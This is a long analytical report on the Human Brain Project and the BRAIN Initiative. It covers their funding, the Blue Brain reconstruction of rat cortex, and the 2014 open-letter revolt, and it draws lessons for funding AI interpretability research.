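# The Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative: two large bets in neuroscience and what they suggest for funding AI interpretability

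## Two programmes launched in 2013 to understand the brain

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a European Union research programme that ran from October 2013 to September 2023. Its best-known aim was to simulate the whole human brain on a computer. The BRAIN Initiative, short for Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies, is a United States government programme that President Barack Obama announced in April 2013. It mainly funds new ways to record, map and alter brain activity. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, runs the largest part of it.

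Neither programme has explained the brain. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review of the HBP by outside experts for the European Commission, concluded that understanding the brain remains one of the hardest questions in science. But the two programmes spent their money differently and had different outcomes. Hundreds of neuroscientists attacked the HBP in an open letter within a year of its start, while the BRAIN Initiative greatly expanded what neuroscientists can measure before its budget fell. Funders of research into the inner workings of AI models now face some of the choices that the two programmes' sponsors faced in 2013.

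### The brain as a network

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron gathers input from other neurons, and when the input is strong enough it fires a spike, an electrical pulse of roughly a thousandth of a second that runs down the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses vastly outnumber neurons. HBP researchers mapped one region of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, or some 8,000 synapses per neuron. These figures come from *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Scientific American's reprint of an August 2023 Nature article.

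Before the BRAIN Initiative, researchers usually recorded from neurons one at a time, measuring each cell's electrical activity, for instance with a fine electrode beside it. William Newsome, a Stanford neurobiologist who helped to lead the planning of the US programme, recalled in an interview that a year's work might yield two or three hundred cells (Weiler, *The BRAIN Initiative*). Newsome compares a neuroscientist to an engineer who takes an unfamiliar device apart to work out what it does. The engineer would want five things, all of which neuroscience was short of in 2013: a parts list, a circuit diagram, a way to measure the signals in the circuit, a way to change those signals to see whether the output changes as predicted, and a theory of how the device works.

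The brain's connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. To draw one in full detail, researchers cut brain tissue into very thin slices, image them with an electron microscope and use software to follow each cell from one slice to the next. Newsome says neuroscientists still disagree about whether a useful map has to include every synapse or only coarser patterns. Even a perfect map would leave out a good deal. Fairhall (2021) pointed out in *In Silico* that the same wiring can compute different things, depending on the ion channels in each cell (pores that let electric charge through the membrane) and on neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond).

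A simulation is a computer program that imitates the activity of such a network. In a detailed simulation, the program calculates each neuron's voltage from its inputs, works out which neurons fire, passes those spikes on to the neurons they connect to, then repeats the calculation for the next fraction of a millisecond. A bottom-up simulation takes its numbers from measurements of single cells and synapses, in the hope that the behaviour of the whole network will follow. According to Pipa and colleagues, researchers still need very large computing resources to run large models at the scale of single cells. A population model needs less computation because it uses one set of equations for the average activity of a large group of neurons. "Simulating the brain" can refer to either of these methods.

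It is also unclear what a finished explanation would look like. Particle physicists can design an experiment to confirm or refute an overarching theory, but Fairhall noted that neuroscientists have no such theory to test. On Fairhall's account, a full explanation of vision, for example, would identify the algorithm that the brain uses, show how neural circuits carry it out, and describe the resulting activity in a small number of variables. A connectome does not provide this by itself, and neither does a simulation, because researchers can reproduce a brain's activity in a program without learning which algorithm the brain uses.

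### What the European Union paid for

The HBP won its funding in a two-year competition run by the European Commission for Flagships, ten-year projects of about €1 billion each. *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* (Abbott, 2013) reported that the Commission chose two projects, the HBP and one on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, led the HBP proposal. Its simulation plan came from the Blue Brain Project, which he had started there in 2005. The Commission therefore chose a scientific plan and its leader in one decision.

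The project's entry in CORDIS, the Commission's database of the research it funds, describes a collaboration to understand the human brain and its diseases "and ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities". Markram made a more specific promise, that the HBP could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the cellular level within a decade. Many neuroscientists doubted this from the start.

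A Commission press release, *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013), announced that each winner was "set to receive one billion euros". The Commission would provide half of this and the participants were to find the rest, according to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Human brain and graphene win FET*. The Commission committed its half in stages. It signed a grant for the first 30 months, and the HBP had to negotiate a new agreement for each phase after that.

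Accounts differ on how much EU funding the HBP received. The Nature article gives a total of €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. Pipa and colleagues, in their assessment for the Commission, attribute the entire €607 million to the EU. The HBP's closing brochure, *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023), supports the Nature article's account, because a note to the €607 million figure reads "including partner contributions".

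The separate grants lead to the same answer. The EU gave €54 million for the first 30 months and then €89 million for 2016 to 2018, the sum reported in Nanowerk's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros from the European Commission*. *The Human Brain Project has entered its third phase* (2018) reports €88 million for 2018 to 2020, and *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020) reports €150 million for the years to 2023. Both are press releases from Forschungszentrum Jülich, the German research centre that later led the project's science. These four grants add up to €381 million, and the €25 million the EU paid towards a separate computing award in 2018 brings the total to exactly €406 million. The panel's wording is therefore a mistake, and about €201 million came from the partners.

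Contrary to the usual account, the Human Brain Project's partners were responsible for more of its funding shortfall than the EU was. The EU paid roughly four-fifths of the €500 million expected of it, while the partners contributed about two-fifths of theirs. The partners' shortfall accounts for three-quarters of the gap between the €607 million total and the widely cited €1 billion.

### What the United States paid for

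In Washington the money came before the plan. The idea grew out of meetings sponsored by the Kavli Foundation, a private science funder, and some of the foundation's people had contacts in the White House. Most neuroscientists first heard of it when Obama alluded to it in his 2013 State of the Union address. Newsome remembers colleagues worrying that nobody had vetted the idea. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, responded by appointing a working group under Newsome and Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University to decide what the programme should do. The group had about six months to produce a first report.

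According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* of April 2013, the BRAIN Initiative aimed to speed up the development of technologies that show how individual cells and circuits interact "at the speed of thought". Its ultimate purpose was to find new ways to treat, cure and prevent disorders such as Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy. The White House put the first year's federal funding at about $100 million, though the parts add up to $110 million: $50 million from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (the Pentagon's research funder), $40 million from NIH and $20 million from the National Science Foundation. Private institutes pledged money on a similar scale. The Allen Institute for Brain Science alone expected to spend more than $60 million a year on related projects.

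The working group's final report of June 2014 asked for much more. It wanted NIH to build up to $400 million a year over fiscal years 2016 to 2020, then spend $500 million a year through 2025. The Society for Neuroscience's *NIH Seeks $4.5 Billion Over 10 Years for BRAIN Initiative* (2014) put the total at $4.5 billion. The group stressed that this money had to add to NIH's existing neuroscience spending.

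Weiler puts the total at roughly $4 billion over ten years, spread across more than 1,500 research projects. That is not far below the amount requested, though the money was never guaranteed, because Congress sets the budget each year. NIH's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains that some of the money comes through ten of the agency's institutes and centres, and the rest through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which set a yearly supplement of varying size up to fiscal year 2026. Under this arrangement, the budget rose to $680 million in 2023 and fell to $321 million by 2025.

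The HBP's €607 million comes to around $670 million at the exchange rate in the Nature article, so the BRAIN Initiative spent about six times as much. Even if the BRAIN Initiative produced more, that would not be enough to show that it was better designed.

### Why funders of AI interpretability might look at them

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. These models are artificial neural networks, very large sets of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. An automatic training process adjusts those strengths until the model performs well, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. A researcher can read every connection strength, and every number the model computes on the way to an answer, and still not know why it gave that answer. Neuroscientists are also trying to explain a large network whose parts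 they can measure but whose workings they do not know. Newsome's term for their job, "reverse engineering", is also a common description of interpretability.

The comparison is limited because neuroscientists in 2013 could measure only a minute fraction of a brain's parts at once, whereas the owner of an AI model has access to all of its wiring and activity. But funders in both fields face much the same problem. They have a large sum to spend on a question that nobody knows how to answer, and must decide whether to back one plan or spread the money over methods that might help with many plans. The brain programmes are useful here because each has a decade of results.

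### Betting on a vision and betting on tools

In this report, a vision bet commits most of a programme's money to one idea of how the problem will be solved. The HBP's simulation was one. If detailed measurements of cells and synapses were enough to rebuild a working brain, the reward would be enormous, but if they were not, much of the effort would have gone into a plan that could not succeed. A tool bet funds instruments, methods and data that researchers with rival ideas can all use. Its success doesn't depend on which idea is right, but somebody must later use the tools to answer the original question, and the funding does not ensure that.

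In Fairhall's account, roughly, the HBP centred on a shared simulation effort, while the BRAIN Initiative funded individual laboratories or small teams to develop technology. Fairhall credits the American successes to spreading the money in this way, which distributed the risk and kept ideas in competition. Fairhall co-authored a 2019 strategy report for the BRAIN Initiative, and so is not a neutral observer. But Fairhall also warns in the same article that tools such as large datasets and general-purpose models are in some sense "safe" projects, because their makers can count progress in neurons measured or simulated without ever having to say which question they have answered.

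The choice is also political, because a visionary promise can raise money that a list of instruments would not. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the HBP, told Nature that the project might not have won its funding without a wildly ambitious goal. Once a project is funded, people judge its results against what it promised.

Both programmes combined different kinds of bet. The HBP was partly a tool-building programme from the start. According to the CORDIS summary, the grant agreement for its first phase committed it to building six computing platforms. One was for brain simulation, and the others covered brain data, supercomputing, medical records, robotics and "neuromorphic" computers, whose circuits imitate neurons. All six were also meant for researchers outside the project.

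The American plan had a scientific goal beyond its instruments. "The focus is not on technology per se," Bargmann and Newsome's group wrote in NIH's *BRAIN 2025*. The tools were meant to serve fundamental insight into how the nervous system works, and the group wanted the second five years to turn increasingly to "fundamental new discoveries about the brain", in NIH's summary. The choice of tools also rested on a scientific view. An instrument that records thousands of neurons at once is worth its price if the brain works through the joint activity of large populations of cells. Newsome says he and his colleagues already believed the brain worked this way when they could record only one neuron at a time.

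Still, Markram's public promises and the critics' attacks both focused on the simulation. His confidence in it came from the Blue Brain Project, which had been trying since 2005 to rebuild a small piece of rat cortex, neuron by neuron.

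## The Blue Brain reconstruction of rat cortex

The Blue Brain Project began as a partnership between IBM and Markram's institute. IBM wanted to show off the Blue Gene/L, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, and Markram wanted to simulate a brain on it. In a 2009 lecture, he promised a simulated human brain within ten years. This history comes from Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the Princeton neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, who doubted the plan. Markram told Noah Hutton, a filmmaker who followed the project for ten years, that the finished simulation would "have a consciousness", as Hutton recounts in Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*. Markram also expected it to let researchers test treatments without experimenting on animals or patients.

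The project's main result appeared six years after the lecture and covered something much smaller. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described a computer model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's cortex, the brain's outer layer, in the area that handles touch from the hind limb. The model contains about 31,000 neurons of 55 shapes, joined by about 37 million synapses. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's entry for the paper lists 1,091 citations.

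The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 2.8 million times as many as the model. Reaching that number would take between 21 and 22 doublings, so to keep the 2009 promise, the team would have had to double the model's size about every ten weeks from the paper's publication until the end of 2019. Faster computers could in principle have helped, but they could not have supplied the measurements, which were already very sparse for this one piece of rat cortex.

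### Building the cells

Researchers recorded from more than 14,000 single neurons in slices of living brain tissue and filled them with a stain that makes the branches visible. Only 2,052 cells took the stain well enough for experts to classify them, and the Blue Brain team traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. Many of the data were older than the project, and a large share came from experiments at the Weizmann Institute in Israel between 1996 and 2002.

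The experts sorted the cells into the 55 shape types by layer (the cortex has six) and by the form of their axons (the output fibres) and dendrites (the branches that collect input). The team also injected steps of electric current into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted them by how they fired. Some fired steadily, while others slowed down or stuttered. There were 11 firing patterns, ten of them in inhibitory neurons, which make their targets less likely to fire. Cells of one shape can have different firing patterns, and combining shape with firing pattern gave 207 types.

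Each of the 207 needed an electrical model. The program divides a traced cell into short compartments and spreads up to 13 kinds of ion channel over them. Equations from earlier research describe how each kind opens and closes as the voltage changes, but nobody had measured how densely each kind sits on each part of every cell. An optimisation program therefore searched for densities that made the model's spikes match the recorded ones in height, width and rate. The team copied these densities into other cells of the same shape, tested the results with stimuli not used in the fitting, and kept the roughly 40% that passed. It ended up with 121,231 different model neurons, many of them copies of traced cells with slightly altered branches. A model that passes fires like the real cell, but its channel densities may still be wrong, since different mixtures of channels can produce similar spikes.

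To position the cells, the team measured the thickness of the layers in six animals. It then filled a six-sided column 2.1 millimetres high, choosing for each position a cell whose branches would reach the right layers. Published counts of neurons ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. The team counted again and found about 109,000.

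### Filling in the wiring

Fifty-five types give 55 × 55 = 3,025 possible kinds of connection, because a connection from type A to type B differs from one from B to A. In 1,941 of these, the axons and dendrites overlap enough for synapses to form. Experimenters had characterised only about 1% of the kinds, according to *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal* (Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues, 2015), a guide to the website where the project published its data and models. In *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits*, Reimann, King and colleagues (2015) found measured synapse numbers for 38 kinds of connection, and estimates of how often two neighbouring cells connect at all for only 14. An algorithm had to supply about 98% of the wiring plan.

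The algorithm first finds touches, the places where an axon passes close enough to a dendrite for a synapse to form. The limit is 2.5 micrometres for excitatory synapses and 0.5 micrometres for inhibitory ones. The model column contained about 600 million touches. If every touch became a synapse, the axons would carry about 18 times as many synapses as anatomists find on real axons. Deleting touches at random lowers the total, but it leaves most connected pairs of cells sharing a single synapse, whereas all the connected pairs that experimenters have studied in the cortex share several.

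Reimann and colleagues therefore pruned in three steps:

1. They deleted touches at random until few pairs of cells had too many.
2. They removed all the touches between pairs that had too few. The cut-off was roughly the average number of synapses for that kind of connection, minus one standard deviation.
3. They deleted whole connections at random until each axon carried a realistic number of synapses per micrometre.

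The third step is biologically justified because some cortical cells can nearly double their connections after stimulation, so a real circuit must have places where neurons could connect but currently do not. About 6% of the touches were kept as synapses. The average model neuron connects to 255 others in the column, with four or five synapses per connection.

The steps need target numbers, and for most kinds of connection nobody had measured any. The team got them from a budget. For a cell of type *a*,

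Σ S(a,b) × P(a,b) × N(b) = L(a) × D(a)

where the sum runs over all types *b* that the cell could connect to. S is the average number of synapses in a connection, P the probability that two cells connect, and N the number of type *b* cells within reach. L is the length of the axon and D the number of synaptic swellings per micrometre of it. Both sides count the synapses that one cell makes. Every measured connection uses up part of the budget and so limits what is left for the unmeasured ones. The authors compare this to solving a Sudoku.

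The budget fixes only the product of S and P, so the team needed another way to find S. In the 38 measured kinds, the number of synapses rose with the number of touches (correlation 0.78), and between excitatory cells it was about 1.5 times the average number of touches. It can exceed that average because the pruning discards pairs with few touches. For example, two large pyramidal cells in layer 5, a common excitatory type, touch in 3.8 places on average, so the rule gives 5.7 synapses. Experimenters had measured 5.6.

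The team then applied this rule wherever measurements were missing. As a check, it also ran the algorithm with predicted values for the 38 measured kinds of connection, and found a significant error in only three. One error was large. For connections from pyramidal cells in the upper layers to a type of inhibitory cell, the model had 8.0 synapses where experimenters had found 3.4. Because the team had fitted the rule to the same 38 kinds, the check is weak evidence about the other 1,900.

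Connection probabilities are a better test because the algorithm did not use the measured values. This table shows the percentage of connected pairs among cells within 100 micrometres of each other.

| From → to | If every touch counted | Model after pruning | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2/3 pyramidal → same type | 55% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Layer 4 spiny stellate → layer 2/3 pyramidal | 36% | 1% | 3% |
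| Layer 5 large pyramidal → same type | 78% | 7% | 12% |
| Layer 5 Martinotti (inhibitory) → layer 5 large pyramidal | 98% | 10% | 33% |

Most of the figures were far off before the pruning and roughly right after it. But the model still differed significantly from the measurements in six of the 14 kinds of connection. All six were in layer 5, and in each the model had too few connections.

### What the model reproduced

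The team ran the model on a supercomputer with NEURON, a standard program for simulating nerve cells. The simulated piece lacked most of its normal input. The team estimated that a fifth of the synapses on these neurons come from other neurons in the column, and that the remaining 147 million belong to fibres from elsewhere. Some simulations included about 2 million of those, from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. In most runs, the team also injected a steady current to bring the cells closer to firing.

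The best result concerned how calcium affects the way neurons fire together. Calcium in the fluid around neurons makes synapses more likely to release their chemical signal. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has. When Markram and colleagues simulated these conditions, the model neurons fired together in slow bursts, about one per second, as neurons in real slices do. At a calcium level closer to a living brain's, the bursts stopped and the neurons fired irregularly and out of step. The team then lowered the calcium in real slices and saw the same change.

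That prediction could have failed. The explanation for it was that lower calcium weakens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones. In the model, a drop from 2 to 1.3 millimoles per litre shifted the balance between them by a factor of about 3.5. The team had put the measured calcium sensitivity of different synapses into the model, so some shift towards inhibition was bound to happen, but nobody had built in the whole network's sudden switch between the two states.

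The team also tried to reproduce experiments on living animals without changing the model's parameters. In one, it imitated a whisker flick by activating 60 fibres from the thalamus. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally fired first, as other researchers had found in anaesthetised rats. Fewer cells went quiet after the stimulus in the model than in the real experiment. In another test, the model contained both "choristers", neurons that fire when those around them do, and "soloists", which fire independently. A study of real brains had found both, though the model seemed to have more choristers.

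The paper describes these results as obtained "without parameter tuning", but the team did choose one important setting, though it left thousands of others alone. It ran all these tests close to the switch between synchronous and irregular firing, which in several tests meant a calcium level of about 1.25 millimoles per litre. According to the paper, the calcium level in a living brain is usually between 0.9 and 1.1, and rises to between 1.2 and 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. Some of the effects vanished when the team moved the model away from the switch.

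The model represents the hind-limb area of a two-week-old rat, but many of the experiments it reproduced used adult animals, other parts of the cortex and sometimes other species. Markram and colleagues called the agreement surprising and took it as a sign that these effects come from basic properties of cortical circuits. They may be right, but the model would also match the experiments if the tests were too loose to distinguish a correct model from an incorrect one.

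### What would count as a wrong result

Seung raised this problem with Hutton in an interview. The project's staff had shown Hutton simulated neural activity on a screen. Seung asked him how he would have known if it was wrong, and Hutton said he wouldn't. Seung then asked how anybody would know which pattern of activity was right. Hutton later asked a junior neuroscientist at the Blue Brain Project about how much random variation a simulation should have. "We can never know what's the right kind of variability," she told him.

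In his book, Seung called the lack of a clear criterion for success a potentially fatal flaw. He credited Markram with unusually realistic model neurons, but also pointed out that Markram had made a similar complaint himself. When a rival at IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain in 2009, Markram wrote to the company's chief technology officer and called it a scam. Seung argued that anyone can run a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain, so Markram needed to show why his own simulation was different.

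Part of Seung's question is easy to answer. Where researchers have recorded from real tissue, a simulated pattern is wrong if it differs from the recordings, and the calcium experiment was a fair test of this kind. Errors are harder to identify where there are no recordings, which is also where a simulation would be most useful. For example, Markram and colleagues used the model to study how far apart two touches must be before a single cell in layer 5 responds to them differently. Many cells could distinguish inputs 150 micrometres apart. The team chose this question because nobody had been able to answer it by experiment, so they had nothing to compare the result with. The team did find one artefact. Cells on one side of the column did better than those on the other, and most of this difference disappeared when the column was surrounded with six more. But this kind of check can only find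 errors that make the model inconsistent with itself.

Markram replied that putting all the data into one model is itself a way to find errors and gaps. He and his colleagues argued that a mismatch between the model and an experiment may point to an unknown biological principle or a mistake in the data. Their best example is the neuron counts. About a dozen published counts were too low to fit with the number of synapses, and the team's new count confirmed that they were too low. The model also showed which missing measurements would matter most, which is useful because experimenters can study only a few of the thousands of kinds of connection.

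*A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* (2019) goes further, claiming that algorithms can predict properties of the wiring that are impossible to measure, such as how many cells of each type connect to a given neuron. Nobody can check these predictions without measuring those properties, but this is starting to become possible as other groups map the real wiring of pieces of mouse cortex.

The problem with Markram's reply is that a disagreement can always be blamed on the data. When the team put published synapse strengths into the model, the cells' responses came out too small. The team decided that the experiments had underestimated the strengths, by a factor of about three for excitatory synapses and two for inhibitory ones, and raised them until the responses matched. Most kinds of connection had never been measured, so it used averages from broad classes. The decision was reasonable,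 because the measuring technique has a known bias and other studies had found errors of a similar size. But the team adjusted the model to fit instead of going back to the tissue, as it had done for the neuron counts. A later test on ten other kinds of connection gave a moderate correlation of 0.6.

Other critics thought the approach was premature. In Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* (2015), the Nobel laureate Edvard Moser argued that researchers need a hypothesis about how the brain works before they simulate it, because without one they cannot decide how much detail to include. The 2015 model includes ion channels but leaves out glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), neuromodulators and any lasting change in the synapses, so it can't learn. Whether these omissions matter depends on what the model is for. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University,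 told Nautilus that a model should simplify in order to reveal general principles. She expected a detailed simulation with many guessed values to end up "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

Markram's team wanted the detail because simpler models had not explained why the cortex has so many types of cell and synapse, and a model that leaves out the types cannot explain this. The calcium result supports including the detail a little, because it depended on differences between types of synapse. But a researcher could probably have found it with a much smaller model built to study calcium.

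I think the critics were right about the larger plan but too dismissive of the reconstruction. The model yielded checkable claims about anatomy and electrical activity, and many held up. But nobody gave it a task that a rat's cortex performs, such as recognising a texture or learning which touch comes before food. The promise of a simulated human brain depended on such abilities appearing once the parts were right, and none of the 2015 tests examined whether they would.

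The roundworm *C. elegans* gave reason for caution about the reconstruction. It has 302 neurons, and researchers had known their wiring, or connectome, since 1986. Yet Christof Koch of the Allen Institute told Nautilus that nobody had a complete model of the animal. Seung explained that this was partly because researchers lacked good models of the worm's cells. He said the Blue Brain Project did have good cell models, but no connectome.

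### Larger models and the end of the project

Much of the later work reused the 2015 model or extended its method. O'Reilly, Iavarone and colleagues began to apply the method to the thalamus in *A data-driven pipeline for digital reconstruction of somatosensory thalamic microcircuitry* (2017). *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* (2020) examined how the structure of the connections among the 2015 model's 31,346 neurons affects their activity.

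*In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* (2021) describes a model made of seven copies of the column, about 219,000 neurons in total, and a simulation of a technique that films voltage changes across the surface of the cortex. The larger model lets researchers study how activity spreads, but its wiring is no more certain, because each copy relies on the same sparse measurements.

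The project also moved from rats to mice and from one column to whole regions. In 2018 it published an atlas of the types, numbers and positions of cells in 737 regions of the mouse brain. Neuroscience News reported that Markram presented later work on predicted wiring as a step towards simulating the entire neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex. In 2019, at the end of Markram's promised ten years, Idan Segev, a senior author on the 2015 paper, said in a talk that a model of the whole mouse cortex was complete. The model had become too demanding for the team's supercomputers, and the researchers were looking at ways to replace each detailed neuron with a small artificial neural network. That would save computing time but give up some of the biological detail on which Markram had staked the project.

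The Blue Brain Project closed in December 2024, almost 20 years after it began, without having simulated a human brain. The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit organisation, took over developing its models and software. The Human Brain Project had turned away from Markram's plan long before, after a revolt against his leadership. The revolt began in 2014, more than a year before the rat cortex paper came out.

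## The 2014 open letter and the restructuring of the Human Brain Project

The revolt's origins went back to 2009, when the European Commission's directorate for digital technology began planning the Flagship competition for reasons at least as much economic as scientific. Officials feared that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing and digital services, according to *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, an October 2015 investigation in Scientific American. Christoph Ebell, by then the HBP's executive director, told the magazine that politicians wanted something to help European industry catch up, and that Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". Ebell also said that when somebody in a meeting asked for a more exciting draft, the new draft would promise more, and before long the scientists were repeating the promises too.

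The Commission called for proposals in July 2010, and six reached the final round. A jury of 25 experts chose the HBP and the graphene project. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, and the rest came from other fields. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret even after the decision, arguing that publicity could harm their careers and the quality of the procedure.

According to *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014), a critique published in Nature, the jury was looking for scientific vision, benefit to society and a large community of participating scientists. A plan could do well on all three and still be impossible to carry out. The neuroscientists Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent admitted that they and many colleagues had joined the proposal without agreeing with all of it. A chance on this scale seemed unlikely to come again, and they trusted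 that everyone would work out the details together later. This partly explains why scientists who doubted the plan from the beginning did not rebel until 2014.

### Three directors and a half-funded budget

The Commission gave almost all the power to design and manage the HBP to Markram's institute in Lausanne and to three executive directors: Markram, the neurologist Richard Frackowiak from the same institute, and the Heidelberg physicist Karlheinz Meier. The graphene project, by contrast, gave the leaders of all its subprojects a seat on the executive board.

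A mediation committee later found that the three men controlled the board of directors, and with it the distribution of money among 112 institutions, as Scientific American reported. Markram and several other board members ran projects that benefited from the board's funding decisions. Markram also reported to the advisory boards while being a member of all of them.

The Commission planned to fund half of the HBP's budget, paying roughly €50 million a year for a core project. The other half was to come from "partnering projects". To set one up, a researcher would have to win a grant from a national or regional agency or a private funder, then apply to the HBP's management to join. Frégnac and Laurent expected the management to demand the researcher's data in return. They asked why anyone would want to join on those terms, and called this half of the money entirely hypothetical.

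The arrangement also gave outside neuroscientists leverage over the project, because the HBP needed them to bring in hundreds of millions of euros and much of its data, and they could refuse.

### The spring 2014 plan

Preparations for the second phase began in January 2014, only three months after the project started. In April the leadership announced that it would sharply reduce experimental neuroscience. At the end of May the three directors decided to drop several parts of the project, including the cognitive neuroscience subproject, which studied topics such as how the brain makes decisions and controls emotion.

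Stanislas Dehaene, the Paris neuroscientist who led the subproject, withdrew from the second phase on 30 May. He complained of bureaucracy and a lack of democratic review, and saw no need to rewrite the project so soon, according to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*. In June the HBP sent the Commission its proposal for a framework partnership agreement, a contract that sets out a Flagship's plan for the following years but provides no funding.

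The critics wrote that the plan had deleted 18 laboratories, whereas Frégnac and Laurent wrote that the subproject's 18 principal investigators had resigned. Both accounts probably refer to the same 18 groups. The plan also ended research on non-human primates and restricted experiments mainly to human brain imaging and atlases. Frégnac and Laurent described such atlases as static catalogues, because they record what is in the brain without testing what it does.

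The directors had plausible reasons for cutting cognitive neuroscience. The Flagship money came from a programme that had mostly funded computing and robotics, and the HBP's formal commitment was to build computing platforms. It could not pay for every good experiment in Europe. But the cut was strange for a project meant to simulate a brain. Someone has to compare the simulation with a real brain performing a task, and the directors were removing the people best placed to do it. The Blue Brain team never made that comparison for its simulated piece of rat cortex.

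### What the signatories wanted

The protest reached the Commission on 7 July 2014 as an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). Its signatories called the aims of the HBP and the BRAIN Initiative noble and worth a significant collective investment, but they objected to how the HBP was pursuing its aims.

The letter's signatories argued that the HBP had been too narrow from the start. Many laboratories had refused to join for that reason, more had left during the first phase, and the June plan narrowed the project again. The signatories thought the HBP would therefore probably miss its goals, and doubted that it could serve as the centre of European brain research.

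They criticized the project's governance more harshly. The Commission was about to review the first phase and the plan for the second, and they predicted that reviewers would find "substantial failures", above all in the quality of governance and in the consortium's flexibility and openness. They wanted an open review by people whose names the Commission would publish, unlike the secret jury of 2013. Nature reported that they also wanted some of the reviewers to join the project's external steering committee afterwards, to make sure that the review's recommendations took effect.

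If the Commission could not meet these conditions, the signatories wanted it to redirect the HBP's funding to grants for individual researchers across neuroscience. This funding came to about €100 million a year, half from the Commission and most of the rest from national funders. The signatories suggested awarding the grants through the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research, which they considered a proven way to do so.

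In the letter's last paragraph, the signatories threatened that if the Commission did neither, they would not apply for partnering projects and would urge their colleagues not to. The pledge covered only the partnering half of the HBP, although headlines described a boycott of the whole project. The partnering half had no guaranteed money, so the threat was well targeted. Frégnac and Laurent warned that the boycott could leave the project's planned databases empty.

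### How the protest grew

Nature counted 154 signatures on the letter when it was delivered. By the afternoon of 8 July there were 379, according to Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*. Two days later, Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reported 517, some of them from the United States. The letter had more than 700 signatories, including students, by 24 July, more than 750 by 4 September, and eventually more than 800.

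Markram told Science|Business that the HBP had to work for Europe's 10,000 neuroscientists, not just 400. By his figure, even 750 signatures would represent at most 7.5% of the field, and nobody polled the rest. But the signatories' prominence was harder to dismiss. The first to sign included directors of leading institutes and Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize three months later.

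The critics also included people who build mathematical models of the brain. Frégnac and Laurent named four centres of theoretical neuroscience, in London, Paris and Jerusalem and across Germany, as largely hostile to the project. One would expect these researchers to be the most sympathetic to a simulation, so the dispute was not simply between experimenters and modellers.

### Objections to the science and to the management

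Peter Dayan, who directed computational neuroscience at University College London and signed the letter, told The Guardian that the goal of simulating the human brain was "radically premature," according to Fierce Biotech's *Row over IT focus of Europe's brain project prompts 280 scientists*. The letter contains little on this point beyond the charge that the project was too narrow. Frégnac and Laurent made the detailed scientific argument two months later.

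They argued that a large simulation makes sense only if it is constrained by data and tests a precise hypothesis, and that the HBP could meet neither condition. Nobody had a detailed connectome, within or across brain areas, from which modellers could work out which neurons to connect. Researchers also had no common format for combining measurements made under different conditions. "Most importantly", they wrote, nobody had formulated any biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. They thought that filling a huge database to feed a simulation, without going back and forth between hypotheses and experiments, would be at best a waste of time and money.

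The missing connectome was a serious gap, but in principle a temporary one. The Blue Brain team already had a method for predicting the wiring from the shapes of the cells, but it did not publish the full reconstruction until October 2015, so in 2014 the critics had to judge the method largely on trust.

Frégnac and Laurent were right that, for the project as a whole, more data would not by itself make up for the lack of hypotheses, but they may have asked for too much. A simulation can produce a testable idea that nobody had put into it, as the calcium result from the rat cortex model showed. But in 2014 the HBP's leaders had little evidence on whether simulation would produce enough of these ideas to justify hundreds of millions of euros.

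Frégnac and Laurent had a separate objection to how the HBP was managed. They pointed out that even a grant of a few tens of thousands of euros normally comes with strict oversight, and that public agencies with experienced managers usually run science projects as complex as the HBP. They worried that a sizeable share of the core budget was going to administration. They doubted that all the partners had seen the 180-page draft of the next agreement, and thought that few knew of plans for a private Swiss foundation to exploit the project's results commercially.

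People could object to the HBP's management without objecting to its science, or the reverse. Dehaene left over the management and never signed the letter. The HBP's own advisory boards conceded that a lack of transparency had caused some of the tension, but they did not turn against the science. Still, the two problems made each other worse. Because three people could redraw the scientific plan, participants who disagreed with it had no reliable way to change it from inside.

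The difference mattered for the settlement too, because a funder can replace a board without deciding whether a simulated brain is possible.

### The replies

The HBP's official statement, which appears in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, was conciliatory. Its members said they were "saddened" by a letter that they felt divided the field, but they accepted that the signatories had important concerns and invited them to discuss the science directly. They added that the HBP was not a funding mechanism and could not include all worthy work at every stage.

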